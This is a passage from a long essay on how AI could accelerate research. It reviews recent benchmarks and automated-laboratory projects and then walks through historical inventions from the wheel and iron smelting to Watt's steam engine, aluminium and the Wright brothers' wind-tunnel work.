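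Guessing would give 50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 did best of the models, averaging 65 per cent, but a simple statistical formula fitted to the company's own data averaged 76 per cent. Letting the models reason for longer generally did not help. The researchers also showed the models 95 pairs of reactions that differed only in the catalyst, the substance added to speed up the reaction. No model picked the successful catalyst significantly more often than chance, though with so few pairs the test could not reliably distinguish a model that was right 55 per cent of the time from one that was guessing.

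A simple formula beat the models because it had been fitted to the laboratory's own results. Much of what the models lacked could therefore be recorded as data, and the models might have done far better with the same records. Wang and colleagues conclude that models need private data and feedback from laboratories. Their company would benefit if others accepted this, but their results support it.

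Biologists often have to adapt a published method to a new experiment. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this with 149 tasks, based on the differences between published laboratory methods and versions that scientists had altered for their own work. For instance, a model might have to adapt a method and say which later steps would also need to change. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2 per cent of the available marks and the other eight models between 34.1 and 47.1 per cent, although all of them could search the internet. Choosing the best of ten answers to each question would have raised Opus 5's score to about 75 per cent.

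The models did comparatively well at reasoning from results to conclusions, and worse when they had to guess which approach an expert would consider best. We would expect this pattern if they lacked tacit knowledge, but Sivakumar and colleagues only looked for it informally. They also chose hard tasks and did not test any scientists, so nobody knows whether an experienced biologist would score 60 or 95 per cent. Some marks may have depended on what a particular laboratory had in stock, which the models could not ask about and an expert from elsewhere could not have guessed either.

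Models newer than those in the two studies are already in use, so the scores may soon be out of date. The chemistry result may change more slowly, because longer reasoning didn't improve the predictions and the missing results were private.

### Getting models to state what experts cannot

People have usually tried to capture tacit knowledge by interviewing experts, which works badly if the experts can't explain what they do. A model could study their behaviour instead. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with maths tutors in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They gave GPT-4o (a model from 2024) 320 conversations in which a child made a mistake, along with replies from a novice and an expert tutor, and asked it to write down how the experts decided what to say.

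The researchers then showed the model's rules to people with no experience of tutoring maths, and asked them to reply to other children's mistakes. Another group received three steps that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors. On a ten-point scale, people without guidance scored about 0.8 points below the experts. The steps from the interviews reduced the gap to 0.4, and the model's rules closed it. When GPT-4o wrote rules without seeing the conversations, they worked no better than the steps from the interviews, so the further improvement came from studying the experts' behaviour.

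This is evidence against the idea that a model can't learn what an expert can't state, but the gain was narrow. The model's rules made replies more caring, for example by reminding tutors to acknowledge the child's effort, but did not make them significantly more useful than the experts' rules did. A language model also graded the replies. And a tutor's skill shows up almost entirely in words, so the conversations recorded nearly everything that mattered, whereas a transcript from a forge would contain very little of the smith's skill.

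Laboratory notebooks preserve some of what published papers leave out, including doubts and failed attempts. *Notes2Skills* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns these notebooks into instructions for AI agents and keeps track of how sure the scientist was. An agent should not discard a reading just because the scientist doubted it, or treat the scientist's statement that some data are invalid as mere opinion. In three real laboratory sessions, it was the only tested system to avoid both kinds of mistake.

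Three sessions are too few to show how reliable the method is. It still misses some instructions and finds others that aren't there. The best version scored 0.737 on a combined measure of these errors, where 1 is perfect. The researchers do not claim to recover expertise that the scientist never recorded. Most scientists would not write down the length of a wire if they thought any length would do.

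### What each kind of AI could learn

A text-trained model could in principle learn nearly all relational knowledge, given access to private records and people willing to answer questions. It could also learn some things its informants had overlooked. For instance, a video of a working TEA laser would show the length of the wire even if nobody mentioned it. The model still could not learn secrets, or causes that leave no trace in the records, like the impurity in Fogbank. To find those causes, it would have to ask for measurements.

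Collins himself has shown that someone can learn a lot about a field through conversation without doing its practical work. In 2006, after years among gravitational-wave physicists, he and a physicist answered the same questions about the field. Nine experts compared the answers without knowing who had written them. Seven could not tell which were the physicist's, and two chose Collins's. Language models learn from far more text than he could read, so they may learn many of a community's standards in the same way, even though Collins classes such knowledge as collective. But standards differ between places and change over time. The villagers have left no writing, so even a model trained on descriptions of every bakery in Paris would need them to explain what they consider a good loaf.

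Somatic knowledge includes both the rule behind a skill and the ability to carry it out. A model could work out how hard a smith strikes and at what angle from video, force measurements and descriptions, and use this to program a machine or correct a beginner. The villagers would still need to practice. Sometimes the model could avoid this problem by suggesting a tool that requires less skill. For example, around 1800 lathe makers began to mount the cutting tool on a sliding rest, so turners no longer had to hold it steady by hand.

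A theory-only model has no relational or collective knowledge, because both consist of facts about particular people and what they do. Its training included nothing about charcoal stores or bakers, so it could not work out what to ask the villagers until they had described their work. It would do better with somatic skills, because it could calculate the rules behind some of them, such as riding a bicycle, Polanyi's example, even if nobody could state those rules.

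## How an AI without a body gets experiments done

When an AI needs a measurement that nobody has made, it has to ask people to make it, send instructions to an automated laboratory or control robots.

### People as the AI's hands

The AI depends on the villagers to do its experiments by hand. When it asks a smith to try a new mixture of ore and charcoal, it learns only what she tells it about the furnace. It gets at most one report a day from each furnace, and she may leave out something important, such as that the charcoal was damp.

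Scientists can use phones and cameras to tell an AI much more, but they often don't. For *Beyond the Desk* (2026), Hou, Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people who do hands-on research, including scientists who make fuel capsules for nuclear fusion and students who test robots in deserts and on volcanoes. Five of the 12 used AI every day, but most of the group used it mainly for programming, planning and writing at a desk.

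AI did sometimes help with physical work. A field researcher building equipment out of acrylic and wood asked ChatGPT which tool and blade to use. Another researcher nearly cancelled a day of experiments because of a faulty graphics card, then used ChatGPT to go through the possible causes. A wrong answer would have done little harm in either case.

The scientists trusted AI much less when mistakes had serious consequences. One asked how much time it saves compared with how much is lost when it is wrong. If advice saves s hours when it is right and loses L hours when it is wrong, following it saves time on average only if the chance of error is below s/(s + L). For advice that saves an hour but could ruin six months of work, or about 1,000 hours, the chance of error has to be below about 0.1 per cent.

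In other cases, the AI could not find out enough to help. The fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and even paper notebooks from its clean room to prevent contamination. One student could not describe how her robot was moving, so ChatGPT could not diagnose the problem. A biochemist said AI could not plan a whole experiment for her because it did not know how the laboratory's rooms and instruments fitted together.

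Hou and colleagues recorded the opinions of 12 people, many of them students, and did not test whether the AI's advice was good. Some of the obstacles also look easy to remove. A video might have shown what the student could not describe, and a laboratory could install a clean camera permanently. The scientists suggested systems that would watch several rooms at once. One scientist's colleague had left an incubator door open, which ended an experiment and wasted weeks. An AI watching the door could have prevented that without being cleverer than the scientists.

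### Laboratories that run from a program

In an automated laboratory, the AI writes a program, and machines run it and return the measurements. Chemists at Carnegie Mellon University built an early example, Coscientist, around GPT-4 in 2023. Coscientist looked up how to run two well-known types of reaction and wrote the code for a machine that dispenses liquids. When its code for a heating device failed, it read the manual and corrected the mistake. People still had to carry the samples from one machine to the next.

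In a harder project that year, robots at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, mixed powders, baked them and examined the products with X-rays, while software picked a new recipe whenever the first one failed. The lab's builders reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, which they believed to be new.

The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues went through the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. In a crystal, X-rays bounce off layers of atoms a distance d apart and reinforce one another at angles θ where 2d sin θ is a whole number of wavelengths, so every crystal produces its own pattern of peaks. Many of the targets were crystals in which two metals occupy separate, regular positions. The chemists thought that in many of the products the metals had mixed at random, in which case those products were already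 known compounds. The patterns of the ordered and mixed crystals may differ in only a few weak peaks, which are easy to miss.

Simple physics shows why the metals might mix. The calculations that produced the targets assumed perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero, but heat favours disorder. When equal numbers of two kinds of atom mix at random, the entropy of a mole of them rises by R ln 2, or about 5.8 joules per kelvin. At 1,200 kelvin, this lowers the free energy by about 6.9 kilojoules. A regular arrangement that is more stable by 5 kilojoules at absolute zero would therefore be less stable than the random one in a furnace at that temperature.

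The journal later corrected the paper (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). The robots had worked, but the software and its makers had misread the results. A better reasoner with the same X-ray data might have avoided the mistake.

Today the A-Lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. It still stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and the robots can't always restart it. When they can't do so at night, a graduate student gets a message, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely. At this speed, even rare faults can stop the work often. If the robots make 1,000 movements a night and one in 500 goes wrong, there will be about two faults a night.

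### Thirty thousand mixtures in six months

In a more recent project, OpenAI's GPT-5 looked for cheaper ways to make proteins outside living cells, in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and many other ingredients. Smith, Wong and colleagues connected the model to a laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston, as they describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 chose how much to use of each ingredient on a fixed list, and software rejected plans that the machines could not carry out. Robots prepared the mixtures in tiny wells, left them for about 20 hours and measured how much of a glowing test protein each had made.

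The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives the total as more than 36,000. The cost of a gram of protein fell to $422, 40 per cent less than the $698 in the best earlier study.

The six 20-hour waits add up to only five days. The rest of the time went partly to plates taking turns in the machines and partly to people fixing problems that GPT-5 could not fix. In the first round, identical mixtures often gave yields that varied by more than 40 per cent. GPT-5 pointed this out in its notes, and the staff changed several stock solutions that were hard to dispense or were forming solids. The typical variation fell to 17 per cent. For comparing averages, this was as useful as having about 5.5 times as many wells, or (40/17)².

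GPT-5 also suggested several cheap ingredients that the earlier study had found important, before anyone had shown it that study. It suggested enzymes too, but the researchers left most of them out because nobody sold them. Before the fourth round, the staff improved the DNA and the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, more data and the earlier study. Results then improved sharply, but nobody can tell how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5.

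Results in the small wells were a poor guide to results in larger containers. When the researchers retested the best mixtures by hand in tubes, the cheapest one made 3.04 grams of protein per litre. In the wells it had made 0.29 grams per litre, the least of the six finalists. The finalist with the highest average yield in the wells came fifth on cost in the tubes, although its yield in the wells had varied a lot. The probable reason for the mismatch is that less oxygen reaches the mixture in a small well, a flaw shared by all the thousands of wells, just as the 25 small crucibles had all shared one.

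OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a similar project with the company Molecule.one. GPT-5.4 helped generate and rank thousands of research proposals, and chemists picked four from the top of the list. For one of these, machines ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. A chemist doing three reactions every working day would need about 13 years to do that many. The average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent. Chemists repeated 14 of the reactions by hand at a normal scale, and 11 improved.

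The project took three months from the first prompt to sending the results to outside experts. Of the other three proposals, two worked and one failed. All four had looked good to the model and the chemists, so somebody had to run the experiments to find out which one was wrong.

### Laboratories built to teach AI

Some companies are building laboratories partly to produce data that AI can learn from. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, founded Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on GNoME, Google DeepMind's search for new crystals. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company planned laboratories where robots mix and heat powders, and its first goal was a superconductor that works at higher temperatures than existing ones.

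Fedus thinks published data are not enough, according to *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a podcast summary by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Papers rarely report failures, and two groups that do the same experiment may get different results. A sentence such as "we synthesised this material" also leaves out a huge number of choices. In his own laboratory, Fedus wants a record of every experiment's hypothesis, procedure and result. Periodic first tried having its scientists wear cameras, but they disliked it, so they now record spoken notes and upload their notebooks.

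Soon after the first small laboratory opened, its scientists had more data than they could interpret, so more thinking would have sped up their work even with the same equipment. In September 2026, the company released its first model, Periodic Neon. It is used to read X-ray diffraction patterns, which is the step that had gone wrong at the A-Lab, and it beat GPT-6 Astra on the company's own benchmark.

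Lila, another American company, says it has run hundreds of thousands of AI-driven experiments in its first "AI Science Factory" and made thousands of discoveries. In July 2026, it announced that three of its proposals had won first-phase awards in the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science. The experiment and discovery totals provide little evidence of how well the AI chose its experiments, which was a weak point of the openly available models in *DiscoverPhysics*.

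### Whether models can design their own experiments

GPT-5 had to choose amounts from a list, but scientists often have to decide what to measure. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) tested this ability with 52 tasks based on the records of real laboratories. In each task, a model receives the notes and data that a laboratory had at a certain point, often when something had gone wrong. In most tasks, the model can then request any experiment in ordinary language. A second AI system looks up the result in the laboratory's later records or, if nobody ran that experiment, estimates it from similar ones. The model has a limited budget and has to write a report, which a third system compares with what the laboratory eventually found.

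Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with an average of 45.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 40.2. The other 11 models scored between 5.4 and 31.7. A report gets zero if any essential part is not fully right. Following the route in the laboratory's own records scored 97.8, so the tasks are solvable, but a scientist starting fresh might not score as high, because that route comes from people who had already found the answer. When Wan and Zhu took away the budget for experiments, neither of the two models they tried passed any task.

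The most common mistake was accepting an explanation without running a test that could rule out others. In one task, a measurement of the sugar in oysters came out about 30 per cent too low. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and decided they were fine. It never tested the step in which someone transferred one microlitre of sample. That step delivered only about 70 per cent of the liquid, enough to account for the whole error.

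A larger budget rarely helped. Only eight of Opus 5.5's 21 failed runs had used nearly all of their budget, and doubling the budget for those eight turned two of them into passes. This fits Sourbut's claim that choosing good experiments is a separate skill, and suggests that a better reasoner could get much more out of the same laboratory. But the test leaves out the physical work, so the models never had to deal with a jammed rack or a dropped sample.

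### Robots in unfamiliar places

The A-Lab's robots can work through the night because every crucible and rack is in the position they were programmed for. Working in an unfamiliar workshop is much harder. An AI controlling a robot there receives camera images, joint positions and sometimes force measurements. It can change anything the robot can reach, grip and lift. It finds out within seconds whether a movement worked, but it may miss a small error, such as the off-centre lid in *RoboUniverse-10K*.

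*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews the evidence on robots and automated laboratories up to the end of August 2026. It concludes that these systems work in limited settings, but nobody has shown they are reliable when left alone in open-ended ones. The number of machines an AI can control has grown faster than the evidence that it can use them dependably. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic previewed a common standard that would let AI agents find and operate many kinds of device. Such a standard could connect an AI to a lathe, but it would not prevent physical failures such as the metal slipping in the clamp.

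The closest evidence comes from household robots. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms that were not in their training data. The robots succeeded at many of the tasks but made frequent mistakes. Mistakes can do more harm in a workshop, where a part clamped loosely in a lathe can wreck the machine.

Ordinary accidents are another difficulty. One scientist whom Hou and colleagues interviewed explained that a person who drops a pipette on the floor puts down whatever is in the other hand, picks up the pipette, replaces it and considers whether to change gloves. The scientist's company had thought about using AI to place delicate samples under a microscope, but decided to leave that to people.

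The same scientist pointed out that it isn't worth automating a task that somebody will do only once. If engineers need 200 hours to set up a robot for a job that takes a person one hour, the robot has to do the job 200 times before it saves any labour. An AI that could set up a working robot in an hour would make automation worthwhile for tasks repeated far fewer times. Until that is possible, an AI with today's industry would probably send repetitive tests to automated laboratories and leave unusual ones to people. The number of robots that industry could build would also limit automation.

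### Which delays an AI can shorten

An AI can remove most of the time lost between experiments, such as the weeks people spend interpreting data and the nights when nobody is working. But it can shorten the experiments themselves only by changing them.

Suppose two powders react in a furnace, and atoms have to travel a distance L through the grains before the reaction is complete. This takes roughly L²/D, where D measures how quickly the atoms move. If the powders need 100 hours with grains 10 micrometres wide, they need about one hour with grains 1 micrometre wide. An AI could work this out and ask for finer powder. But long grinding can add dirt from the mill, and fine powder has more surface to absorb moisture, so the faster reaction may give a different product.

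Calculation can sometimes replace such experiments. Berkeley Lab (2026) describes a model that simulates how barium oxide and titanium dioxide react as they are heated. It correctly predicted the intermediate compounds, final products and impurities that chemists had recorded over several decades. The researchers trained part of it on oxides of barium and titanium, so they would have to retrain it for other materials.

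A recipe for making a new material is often harder to find than a promising structure. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* asked seven language models to search for materials that could carry heat out of computer chips. All seven found candidates that looked good in calculations, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged four per run. Only one candidate across all the models had a plausible recipe. The company is trying to make the materials in its own laboratory.

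### A 10,000-hour test in four days

Engineers can speed up some slow tests by raising the temperature. Metal under a steady load at high temperature gradually stretches until it breaks. This stretching, called creep, limits the life of turbine blades in jet engines. A full test of a blade that needs to last 10,000 hours at 1,100 kelvin (about 830°C) would take nearly 14 months.

The metal stretches because atoms jump past their neighbours, and they jump more often when it is hotter. Under a fixed load, the time to failure is approximately t = A × e^(Q/RT), where T is the temperature in kelvin, Q is the energy needed for a jump, R is the gas constant and A is a constant for the material. Taking logarithms to base 10 and rearranging gives

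T × (C + log t) = Q/(2.3R), where C = −log A.

The right-hand side does not depend on temperature, so the left-hand side must stay the same when the temperature changes. Frank Larson and James Miller of General Electric published this rule in 1952. C is about 20 for many alloys when t is in hours.

For 10,000 hours at 1,100 kelvin, the left-hand side is 1,100 × (20 + 4) = 26,400. At 1,200 kelvin, 20 + log t must equal 26,400/1,200 = 22, so log t is 2 and t is 100 hours. The designer can heat the metal another 100 degrees and have a result in about four days.

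The answer is sensitive to small errors in the temperature and in C. If the furnace is really at 1,210 kelvin, the metal will break after about 66 hours instead of 100. Metal that lasts 100 hours at 1,200 kelvin will last about 6,600 hours at 1,100 kelvin if C is 18, and about 15,000 if C is 22. Engineers can reduce this uncertainty by testing their own alloy at several temperatures and calculating its C.

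It is much harder to be sure that the metal fails in the same way at both temperatures. Suppose the alloy can also fail because cracks slowly spread along the boundaries between its crystals, and that this process needs only half as much energy. Cooling the metal from 1,200 to 1,100 kelvin then slows the stretching 100-fold but the cracking only 10-fold. If cracking would take 300 hours at 1,200 kelvin, the times are:

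| Temperature | Failure by stretching | Failure by cracking |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 K | 100 hours | 300 hours |
| 1,150 K | 900 hours | 900 hours |
| 1,125 K | 2,900 hours | 1,600 hours |
| 1,100 K | 10,000 hours | 3,000 hours |

In the four-day test, the metal stretches and breaks before the cracks matter, so the designer expects the blade to last 10,000 hours. In the engine, the blade cracks after 3,000 hours. A second test at 1,150 kelvin takes more than five weeks and still seems to confirm the prediction, because the metal breaks at about the expected time. The designer would have to test at 1,125 kelvin for more than two months to see the metal break clearly earlier than predicted.

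A hotter test would be even less reliable. Under the rule, a test at 1,300 kelvin would take only about two hours, but the tiny particles that strengthen some nickel alloys start to dissolve at such temperatures, so the test would measure a weaker metal.

An AI could shorten the check by looking for the small cracks that cause the metal to break, instead of waiting for the break. It could ask someone to hold several samples at 1,100 kelvin, take one out after a few hundred hours, cut it open and examine it under a microscope. The AI would need to suspect cracking, or at least know what undamaged metal looks like. An early look would miss damage that started only after 2,000 hours.

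Engineers have run into this problem with the chromium steels used in power stations. In the 2000s, Japanese and European experts lowered their estimates of the long-term strength of several of these steels, because tests lasting years had shown that they weakened faster than shorter tests had suggested. In some of them, coarse particles had replaced the fine ones that gave the steel its strength. An AI might have calculated in advance that the coarse particles were more stable. But to predict whether they would take 1,000 hours or 100,000 to form, it would have needed a very accurate value for the energy barrier. At 900 kelvin, near the temperature of the hottest steam pipes, an error of 34 kilojoules per mole changes the predicted time about 100-fold.

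## Which steps from the wheel to orbit theory could have shortened

An adviser that knew modern physics would have saved people the most time when they had the tools and lacked only an idea. When the tools were missing, it could at best have told people which ones to make first. Missing ideas and missing tools both delayed James Watt's steam engine, and scholars still disagree about which delayed the wheel.

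### The wheel and its axle

In Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel*, the anthropologist David Anthony attributes the wheel's late invention to a lack of metal tools. The ends of an axle and the holes in the wheels must be smooth and nearly round, and must fit closely but loosely enough to turn. Carpenters needed metal chisels to cut them that well, and cast copper chisels became common in the Near East only after about 4000 BC. Wheeled vehicles followed within about 500 years. Anthony also thinks nobody could have developed the design in stages, because a wheel and axle works only if every part is right.

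Alacoque, Bulliet and James (2024), in *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design*, argue that people did develop it in stages. They suggest that copper miners in the Carpathian Mountains first moved boxes of ore on loose logs, then cut sockets in the boxes so that the logs travelled with them. The logs now rubbed against the sockets, but the miners could grease them, and they could reduce the effort further by thinning the middle of each log. Pushing a load of weight W takes a force of roughly

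μ × W × r/R,

where μ measures the friction in the socket, r is the radius of the log's middle and R is the radius of its ends. With a 200-kilogram load and μ at 0.3, a plain log takes about 590 newtons. A log with its middle cut to a tenth of the thickness takes about 60.

The researchers gave a design program this relation, the properties of wood and a plain roller to start from. Through many small changes, it turned the roller into two wheels joined by a thin axle. But they had looked for a starting point and a goal that would lead to a wheel, so the result shows only that people could have reached the wheel gradually. They have no direct evidence of rollers in the Carpathians. Their main evidence is more than 150 clay mugs shaped like four-wheeled wagons, from a culture that had formed by 3600 BC.

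If Anthony is right, an adviser could not have replaced the chisels, but it could have explained how thick to make the axle. A wooden axle's strength is proportional to the cube of its thickness and inversely proportional to its length, so an axle half as long can be about a fifth thinner, which reduces friction by a fifth. Early builders found this compromise themselves and made narrow wagons. An adviser could also have pointed out a fault in the first axles, which turned together with their wheels. If the wheels are 1.2 metres apart and the cart turns in a circle with a 5-metre radius, the outer wheel must travel 27 per cent further than the inner one, so one of them must drag. According to Alacoque and colleagues, people took some 500 years to let the wheels turn separately.

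Some people knew about wheels but had little use for them. Craftsmen in Mexico made wheeled figurines long before Columbus, but nobody there built carts. The University of Kiel's *Smelting Wrought Iron, Steel and Cast Iron* attributes this to a lack of draught animals and poor roads. In the Middle East, carts disappeared between about 200 and 500 AD. Richard Bulliet, one of the three researchers behind the roller theory, concluded that traders had switched to camels because they were cheaper, according to Columbia News' *Professor's Freewheeling Investigation of Wheels*.

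### Iron and steel

Copper melts at 1,085°C, so smiths who can cast it already have a furnace nearly hot enough to make iron. Carbon monoxide from burning charcoal starts to pull oxygen out of iron ore below 800°C. To separate the metal from the waste rock, the smiths have to melt the rock into slag, which takes well over 1,100°C. The iron itself stays solid and collects as a spongy lump called a bloom. Iron with about 4 per cent carbon melts at roughly 1,140°C, but pure iron melts only at 1,538°C, hotter than smiths could make their furnaces for most of history.

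According to the University of Kiel page, the coppersmiths of 1200 BC could have made wrought iron, steel or cast iron in their existing furnaces with a few small changes and more charcoal. By then, people had been smelting copper for more than 3,000 years, so an adviser could plausibly have brought iron forward by a thousand years or more. This is probably the largest time saving on the way to orbit. The villagers might even have skipped bronze, which needs tin from distant mines.

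The villagers would still have had to work out a local recipe. People who build bloom furnaces today get anything from soft iron to very hard steel, and nearly 1,000 ancient iron objects contained about 0.5 per cent carbon on average, which makes them steel. Simple chemical theory predicts that these furnaces make only iron with almost no carbon, and scholars long believed this. The theory is correct but incomplete, because it leaves out how ore, gas and slag move through the furnace. An adviser using it would have told the villagers to expect the wrong metal. Roman recipes for Alpine ore would also have failed in northern Germany, where smiths used bog ore.

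Controlling the carbon took much longer. The University of Kiel's *Making Steel up to 1870* describes how smiths made steel for centuries without knowing that carbon hardened it. Some may have believed, following Aristotle, that steel was especially pure iron. Swedish smiths in the late Middle Ages burned the carbon out of melted cast iron to make iron that was supposed to be soft, but five samples ranged from 0.16 to 0.97 per cent carbon. French chemists identified carbon's role only in 1786.

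One sentence about carbon would have helped these smiths a great deal. To make steel with 0.8 per cent carbon from cast iron with 4 per cent and soft iron with 0.1 per cent, they would need a mixture with about 18 per cent cast iron, since 0.18 × 4 + 0.82 × 0.1 ≈ 0.8. Smiths around Brescia in Italy were combining the two metals by about 1500, using a process they kept secret. An adviser could also have warned them that carbon soaks into solid iron very slowly. At 1,000°C it penetrates about 3 millimetres in three hours, and because the time grows with the square of the depth, 9 millimetres takes 27 hours.

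Chemistry could also have saved time later, in steelmaking. In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced that blowing air through molten cast iron turned it into steel without extra fuel, because the burning carbon and silicon kept it hot. The first manufacturers to buy his process made brittle steel because their ore contained much more phosphorus than his. Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist solved the problem in the late 1870s with a furnace lining rich in lime. A chemist who knew how phosphorus behaves could have suggested that lining in 1856.

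### Watt's condenser and Wilkinson's boring mill

In Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. The water also cooled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam wasted much of its heat warming the metal again. In the spring of 1765, Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel that stayed cold while the cylinder stayed hot. Within a day or two he had worked out the whole engine in his mind.

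Watt took another ten years to make a full-sized engine that worked well, according to Roe's *English and American Tool Builders* (1916). He was a skilled instrument maker and his small model ran fairly well, but nobody could make him a large cylinder that was round enough. One cylinder, 18 inches wide, was three-eighths of an inch wider in one direction than in the other. A round piston that just fitted the narrow way would have left gaps with a total area of about 5.3 square inches. Watt stuffed the gaps with cork, oiled rags, paper and old hats, but steam still escaped. The engineer John Smeaton reported that "neither the tools nor the workmen existed" to build the engine precisely enough.

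Smeaton had designed a boring machine in 1769. Its cutter sat on the end of a long bar supported only at the other end, so it tended to follow the uneven surface of the casting. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson ran a heavier bar through the cylinder and supported it at both ends. Two years later, Watt's partner Matthew Boulton wrote that Wilkinson had bored a 50-inch cylinder with an error smaller than the thickness of an old shilling. If the coin was about a twentieth of an inch thick, Wilkinson's cylinder was about 20 times more accurate for its size than Watt's bad one. The Science Museum Group's *Cast iron boring bar and boring head* describes the surviving bar and says that Boulton and Watt's success depended entirely on such accuracy.

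The missing tool also depended on a new idea, which was to support the bar at both ends. Under the same force, a bar supported this way sags in the middle by only a sixteenth as much as its tip would if it were fixed at one end, like Karvonen's brass part. Foundries already had iron bars and water wheels, so an AI adviser could have told Watt in 1765 to have a mill like Wilkinson's built. If it had described both the condenser and the mill to Newcomen, it might have saved fifty years.

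Getting the mill to work would have taken some of that time. Boulton and Watt's boring mill vibrated when they first tried it in December 1796, more than twenty years after Wilkinson's success. According to Grace's Guide's *Early Boring Mills*, the engineers changed the gears, fitted belts, ordered a larger bar and put the mill into service in October 1799. Boring its first cylinder, 64 inches wide, took 27 and a half days. A lack of money had also delayed Watt. He spent years surveying canals to support his family, and his first backer went bankrupt.

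Watt also used geometry to make up for a missing tool. In the 1780s he needed to guide the piston rod in a straight line, but the planing machine, which could cut long, flat guides, was still thirty years away. He designed a set of hinged rods whose swinging movements nearly cancelled out, so that one point moved almost straight up and down. Drawings alone often achieved less. A French book of 1717 showed a sliding rest for lathes some eighty years before Henry Maudslay built one good enough for general use.

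### Cheap aluminium

Aluminium is the most common metal in the Earth's crust, but nobody isolated it until 1825, when Ørsted obtained a small, impure lump. Aluminium binds oxygen so tightly that charcoal removes the oxygen only at around 2,000°C, and even then the product is mostly a mixture of metal and carbide. From the 1850s, manufacturers made aluminium with sodium instead, at great expense.

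In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, both in their early twenties, independently found a cheaper way to make aluminium. They dissolved aluminium oxide in a melted mineral called cryolite, at about 1,000°C, and passed an electric current through it. Within a decade the price of aluminium had fallen by more than 90 per cent.

The process takes a lot of electricity. Each aluminium atom needs three electrons, so a kilogram needs about 10.7 million coulombs of charge. At 4.5 volts, that comes to 48 megajoules, or about 13 kilowatt-hours. A strong horse working at 750 watts would have to turn a perfectly efficient generator for 18 hours to make one kilogram. Chemists produced aluminium with batteries in 1854, but the batteries used up costly zinc. Making aluminium cheaply required a practical generator, which engineers developed around 1870.

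Michael Faraday discovered the principle of the generator in 1831, building on Ørsted's discovery. Smiths had little chance of arriving at a generator by tinkering, because they would see nothing in a forge to suggest that moving a magnet past a wire produces a current. An adviser could have explained the principle to anyone with copper wire, iron and a water wheel, perhaps centuries earlier. The Roots of Progress, a website about the history of technology, lists the telegraph as another invention that soon followed the theory of electromagnetism.

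A theory-only model would still have had to find something that dissolves aluminium oxide. Cryolite does, and its only large natural deposit was in Greenland, although chemists can also make it from more common minerals. A text-trained model would have learned about both the deposit and the synthetic version from its training data.

### Powered flight

The Wright brothers used aluminium for the crankcase of their engine, but their hardest problems were with lift and control. They designed their first gliders with the standard equation of the time,

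L = k × V² × A × c.

Here L is the lift in pounds, V the air speed in miles per hour and A the wing area in square feet. The number k, called Smeaton's coefficient after the same John Smeaton, is the force of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a flat plate of one square foot. The number c depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The brothers took k as 0.005 and used values of c that the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had measured.

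The Wright brothers designed their 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds, including the pilot, in a 15-mile-an-hour wind. According to NASA, they measured only a third of the predicted lift. The true value of the pressure coefficient k is about 0.0033, which alone lowers the prediction to 165 pounds and explains roughly half the shortfall. Much of the rest came from using Lilienthal's numbers, which another NASA page says were right for his wings but did not apply to wings of a very different shape.

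Orville and Wilbur Wright recall in *The Early History of the Airplane* that they trusted the published data completely at first but eventually discarded them, because "truth and error were everywhere so intimately mixed". In the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel and a balance that compared the lift of a small model wing with the force on a flat plate. They tabulated results for nearly 50 shapes, each at 19 angles spaced 2.5 degrees apart from 0 to 45 degrees. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission counts 38 shapes and says the brothers had their main results by mid-December.

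The force on a square plate seemed greater at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, a result so strange that they nearly distrusted the balance. They tested it with a weather vane that had two plates set 80 degrees apart. If the tables were right, the vane could not stay pointed into the wind with both plates at 40 degrees, because any small turn would increase the force on the plate at the smaller angle and turn the vane further. The vane swung to one side, as predicted.

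An adviser could have corrected part of k with a short calculation. Air of ordinary density moving at one mile an hour has a pressure of ½ρV², which is 0.0026 pounds per square foot. The force on the plate is about 1.28 times that because of how air swirls behind it. Finding that factor takes a measurement or a large simulation. Ludwig Prandtl's later formulas, which correct a wing's lift for its length and width, would have helped the brothers convert Lilienthal's numbers. The formulas fail at steep angles, when the air stops following the wing, so the brothers would still have wanted some tests, though probably far fewer.

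The Wrights replaced one set of experiments with theory. They could not afford a long series of propeller tests, and marine engineers had only rules of thumb. The brothers saw a propeller as a wing moving in a spiral, so they expected to design one easily from their tables of wing measurements. But they argued for months about how the propeller, the aircraft and the moving air affected one another before they could calculate a suitable shape. Their first propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than those of the better-funded Hiram Maxim and Samuel Langley. The calculation worked because they had already measured the wings. Durand and Lesley tested their 125 propellers in the following decades to produce a catalogue for many different aircraft, rather than a good design for one.

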